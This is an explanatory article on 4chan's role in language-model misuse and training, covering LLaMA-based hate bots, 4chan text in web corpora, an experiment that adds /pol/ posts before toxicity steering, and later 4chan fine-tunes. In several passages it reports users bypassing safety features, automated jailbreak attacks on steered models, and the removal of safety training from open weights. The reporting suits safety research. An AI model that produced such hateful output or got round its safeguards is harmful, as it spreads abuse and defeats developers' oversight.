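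Some of the misuse did not depend on the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, put the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on the chat service Discord as a bot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

In June 2023, *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) reported that 4chan users had altered LLaMA within two weeks of the leak to make chatbots that voiced antisemitic conspiracy theories, played demeaning stereotypes of minorities or wrote violent stories. The posts and screenshots it cites from the site are good evidence that people made such bots and enjoyed showing them off, but they can't show how many people used the bots or whether the bots radicalized anyone. Siegel also describes users bypassing LLaMA's built-in safety features, but the raw model had few, if any. Some of the bots ran on Character.AI,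 a commercial service, and copies of GPT-4chan had been circulating since 2022, so these users already had other ways to make a bigoted chatbot. The leak gave them a better model and more control over it.

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Anyone who accepted its terms could download the weights and use them for most commercial purposes, and some developers went on to train Llama models on 4chan posts. The leak may have contributed to Meta's change of policy, since restricting the first model had achieved so little, but the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had been arguing for open release long before the leak.

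The policy has since changed twice. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release its weights. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*, described Zuckerberg's renewed support for open releases that August, and Meta announced an open-weight model on October 15 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 408 GB even at 4 bits each, though Meta advertises it for a high-end Apple desktop. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

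Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Muse Spark Open received extra safety training and met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework before release. The senators had asked for this sort of assessment in 2023. The thresholds probably matter more than the extra training, because they can stop a release, while users can remove safety training by training the model further.

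## 4chan posts as training data

Developers can train a model on 4chan text without choosing to, because most pretraining text comes from automatic copies of the public web, which includes 4chan. Other developers have added 4chan posts on purpose, usually to make a model that writes like the site's users, but in one experiment to make a model that is easier to keep polite.

### What web crawls pick up

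Pretraining datasets usually start with Common Crawl, which Baack (2024) describes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* as the largest freely available collection of web crawl data. Common Crawl probably captures little of 4chan directly, since a crawler can collect only the threads that are up when it visits.

The volunteer archives have far more for a crawler to find, although some are hard to copy. For Rolling Stone's *The Measure of Hate on 4Chan*, a reporter and a programmer tried to scrape 4plebs, which archives /pol/. They had to make 11 requests for each of about 30,000 pages. After they had spent two days on this, 4plebs put its data on archive.org, where anyone could download it.

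The best-documented web corpus is C4, a filtered version of one Common Crawl snapshot. In April 2023 The Washington Post published an analysis of the websites in it. Two of the newspaper's journalists explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* that the Allen Institute for AI gave them a list of all 15.7 million domains, which they ranked by number of tokens. They found a "disturbing amount" of offensive material in the supposedly clean dataset. GBA Global's *Google's Mega-Library for ML Training Includes 4chan and Other Web Sewers* (2023) reports that C4 includes 4chan, but the article is a poor source because it presents C4 as something Google had just announced when the dataset was about three years old.

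A site can be on the list and still have supplied very little of the text. The programmer Willison (2023) found his own blog in 106,649th place, with 189,767 tokens, or about one in a million. The thousand largest domains together supplied only 8 percent of the text.

C4's filter also works against 4chan, because it drops any page that contains a word from a list of offensive terms. /pol/ threads average about 41 posts. If one post in 20 contained a listed word, and these posts were spread randomly across threads, only 12 percent of threads of that length would pass the filter. The remaining pages probably come from tamer boards or unusually short threads.

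Word lists miss a lot of toxic text, however. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 0.01 percent of C4's documents were toxic according to a word list, but 5.75 percent according to a trained classifier. The classifier's figure is probably somewhat inflated, because one flagged sentence was enough to count a whole document as toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to grade 3 million pages and rated 2.11 percent of the C4 pages as toxic, compared with 4.1 percent of the pages from unfiltered Common Crawl. More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual.

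Many newer corpora block whole sites instead. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that FineWeb and the training data of Llama 3 both use blacklists of web addresses, and that these mainly catch pornography rather than other kinds of offensive text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one such list, with about 4.6 million addresses. Its maintainers meant it for universities, and nearly all the entries are adult sites. 4chan has pornographic boards but is also a general discussion site, so it isn't clear whether such a list would block it.

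Developers can exclude a message board from training data by name, as *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) did with 5ch.net, the successor to Nishimura's old board 2channel.

All of this concerns open corpora. Nobody outside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can say how much 4chan text, if any, their closed models were trained on.

### Adding 4chan to make a model less toxic

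Developers filter toxic text out of training data because a model trained to predict hateful posts will write them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering could backfire. Most people use a model only after its developer has trained or adjusted it further, and a model trained on little hateful text may not represent it distinctly enough for those later changes to suppress it well. They proposed including toxic text in the initial training data and suppressing the behavior afterward.

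The argument depends on how models store concepts. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept then disturbs others. Li and colleagues measured the overlap of concept i as

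overlap(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to every other and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

The researchers first tested this on a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 artificial sequences to store. With so few dimensions, some pair of sequences must overlap by at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or 0.43. When one group of sequences was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped heavily with the others. As the researchers added examples of that group, the overlap fell toward the average for the rest, around 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text should represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts.

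For the real experiment they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version got the same clean text from C4. To this they added /pol/ posts from the dataset that Kilcher had used, from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. (The totals they give, 20.1 billion tokens without 4chan and 25.7 billion with the most, put the top share at nearer 22 percent.)

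General ability hardly changed. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, went from 31.2 percent with no 4chan data to 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan data. Guessing would get 25 percent, so the exam is too hard to show much about such a small model. The average over eight easier tests stayed at 51 or 52 percent.

Li and colleagues then checked whether 4chan data had given the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, a unit that combines information from different tokens. When 4chan made up 25 percent of the training data, the probes were on average 0.67 to 1.18 points more accurate. The average gain was small, but more heads now had highly accurate probes, and the next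 step uses only the best heads.

That step is steering. The researchers picked 30 heads and shifted their activity away from the toxic direction while the model was writing. In simplified form, they replaced a head's activity a with

a − αv,

where v is the toxic direction and α is the strength, set to 4, 8 or 12. Steering doesn't change the weights, so users can turn it up or down.

Li and colleagues scored the results with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and reported the scores on a scale of 0 to 100. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Perspective was trained on forum comments that people had marked for obscenity, insults, threats or attacks on identity, and it rates a text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). Li and colleagues used 3,000 prompts about 13 demographic groups from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set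 of unfinished sentences that had drawn toxic completions from GPT-2. They also measured the average prediction loss on ordinary web text to see how much each method damaged the model.

| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
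| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model is clearly worse without steering, but with weak steering it is much better on ToxiGen and somewhat better on Real Toxicity Prompts, with nearly the same loss.

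The same steering setting does more damage to the 4chan model than to the clean one, so comparing them straight across the lower rows is misleading. Strong steering raises the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so it typically gives the correct next token only about half the probability it gave before. The fair comparison is between settings with similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model has a much lower toxicity score on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but a higher one on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). A straight line between the clean model's last two results gives about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the models are effectively tied on Real Toxicity Prompts.

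The difference may be partly because the probes were trained to detect toxicity on ToxiGen's own sentences. If the steering used those probes, as seems likely, it had an advantage on that test. Li and colleagues also chose the 10 percent model because it did best on ToxiGen under steering, which inflates the result a little more.

The case for 4chan data is stronger with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the 10 percent model scored 27.5 and 13.0. Their losses were almost equal, at 2.71 and 2.73. The improvement is large on both tests and doesn't depend on the probes. With supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the gain was only about two points on each test, so the benefit varies a lot with the method.

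The researchers also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using a program that searches for text that will make a model comply. Without steering, the attacks worked about 80 percent of the time on either model. With strong steering, they worked 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be chance, and strong steering also reduced the 4chan model's abilities much more.

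### How far the result carries

Most of the 4chan data that Li and colleagues added was probably people arguing, joking and replying to each other. Li and colleagues call the data "completely toxic", then "almost" completely toxic a few lines later, but Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative Data Refinement* that 100,000 pairs of posts from the same dataset had a mean Perspective score of 0.19 out of 1, compared with 0.14 for ordinary conversations written by Google's Gemini. The average could hide a vile minority of posts, and Perspective may miss coded slurs or sarcasm.

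The result is harder to interpret because no model was trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts instead, so the experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from that of extra conversation. My guess is that toxicity helped somewhat, given the better probes.

Another concern is size, since a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens are tiny by current standards. The crowding that the theory describes should ease in a model with more dimensions. Large corpora may also contain enough toxic text already. *Towards Safer Pretraining* put ideological harm, its category closest to /pol/, at 0.24 percent of Common Crawl pages. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the most that Meta used for LLaMA, that would be about 3.4 billion tokens. The 10 percent model was trained on only about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. If the absolute amount matters more than the proportion, a developer working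 at that scale might gain nothing by adding more toxic text.

No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several papers are relevant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different subject. Models trained on examples of AIs reasoning through high-stakes decisions and making good choices behaved better than models trained without them. The paper still recommends filtering some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

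*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports more mixed results. It describes models that were trained on data with medical knowledge removed and then taught to refuse medical questions. Removing whole documents made the models harder to control, much as Li and colleagues would predict, and they also refused ordinary requests. Removing only the medical tokens made control easier. The paper suggests that medicine is a simpler case than toxicity because a model can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic posts consist largely of words it has seen elsewhere.

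The most direct challenge comes from *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which tries to stop a model from learning toxicity at all. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and discourages the model from learning them. Combined with later safety training, this made models 10 to 30 times less toxic than models with neither. These models did well without the toxic direction that steering relies on. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model, so it is unclear which works better.

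The choice may depend on who holds the weights, because anyone who has them can turn off the steering, and without it the model trained on 4chan posts is more toxic than the one trained on clean data.

Jiang and colleagues propose a third option, rewriting the posts before training. They had Gemini remove the offensive parts of their 100,000 pairs, which lowered the mean score from 0.19 to 0.13. They then fine-tuned a small Gemini model on the result and quizzed it on claims taken from the posts. It got 92 percent right, which shows that the information survived the rewriting but not that it was true. The model also sounded more human. A larger Gemini model failed to recognize its replies as machine-written 31 percent of the time, up from about 4 percent.

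### Later models that imitate 4chan

Hobbyists have continued to make successors to GPT-4chan. The developer v2ray released two in early 2025, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. The training posts are mostly from 2023 and exclude /pol/. In the *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray called 4chan a good source because of its "coherent replies and nice topics", and said it was fun to get instant replies without visiting the site. v2ray also asks people to moderate the output before posting it online, but nothing enforces this. *GPT4chan-8B* lists the smaller model under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Neither page gives test results.

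Yotsuba is closer to the original. Its developer trained Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, on more than 2 million /pol/ threads. According to frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, only verifiably legitimate researchers, institutions and safety teams can have the weights, although anyone can try the model on the developer's website. The license forbids showing its output to people who haven't agreed to see it, which would have ruled out Kilcher's bots.

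frzr-labs tested Yotsuba against the unmodified Qwen on 14 benchmarks, and it did worse on 12 of them. TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5, whereas Kilcher had reported a rise for GPT-4chan. The developer blames conspiracy theories and satire for this. But one of the mathematics tests fell even further, from 36.3 to 27.8, and conspiracy theories don't explain that very well. General damage from the fine-tuning would account for both. It would also fit Andrey Kurenkov's view that damage explained GPT-4chan's higher score.

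SicariusSicariiStuff (2026), in *Assistant_Pepe_70B*, draws the opposite lesson from another model. This Llama fine-tune reportedly scored above 35 on the UGI leaderboard's measure of general intelligence, compared with about 31 for two of Meta's own Llama chat models. The model's maker says this strengthens the speculation that 4chan data makes models smarter. It might, but there is no version trained without the 4chan data to compare it with. The model also solved two trick questions, one about whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 meters away. A smaller version trained on the same data never got both right, which suggests that the data alone doesn't explain the result.

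### Consent and control

In 2022, critics of GPT-4chan objected that the people who read the bots' posts had not consented. The people who wrote the training posts have a different grievance, that someone took their words for a purpose they had never heard of. Even Yotsuba's strict license requires consent only from readers, not from the people who wrote the posts.

Posters can reasonably object that they wrote on a site where threads disappear, and that a dataset makes their words permanent. But they published them where anyone could read and copy them, and most knew that archives existed. Posters would struggle to get a post removed from a dataset, because a developer would want proof of who wrote it, and usually the only proof is a tripcode or 4chan's own logs.

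Anonymity gives posters some protection, since a model can't learn a poster's name from a post that doesn't include it. The people they write about are at greater risk, especially on a site with a history of harassment campaigns. Jiang and colleagues showed the risk using descriptions of invented companies. A model trained on the raw descriptions correctly answered 26 percent of questions about private details. A model trained on versions that Gemini had rewritten to remove those details answered none correctly, but it still answered most of the public questions that the first model had got right.

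Existing opt-outs apply to websites rather than individual authors. A site's operators can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, which developers can choose to respect. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led project that left out web addresses whose sites had no such file or had used it to refuse Common Crawl's crawler. Only 4chan's operators can refuse on behalf of its users, and each archive's operators decide for their own site.

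There is no known deal licensing 4chan's posts to an AI company, and no known announcement that the site blocks AI crawlers. *4TCT, A 4chan Text Collection Tool* (2023) describes a program that collects posts through the site's public interface but leaves out pictures because of the legal risk of storing them. Nishimura could close the interface or block crawlers, but that would affect only new threads.
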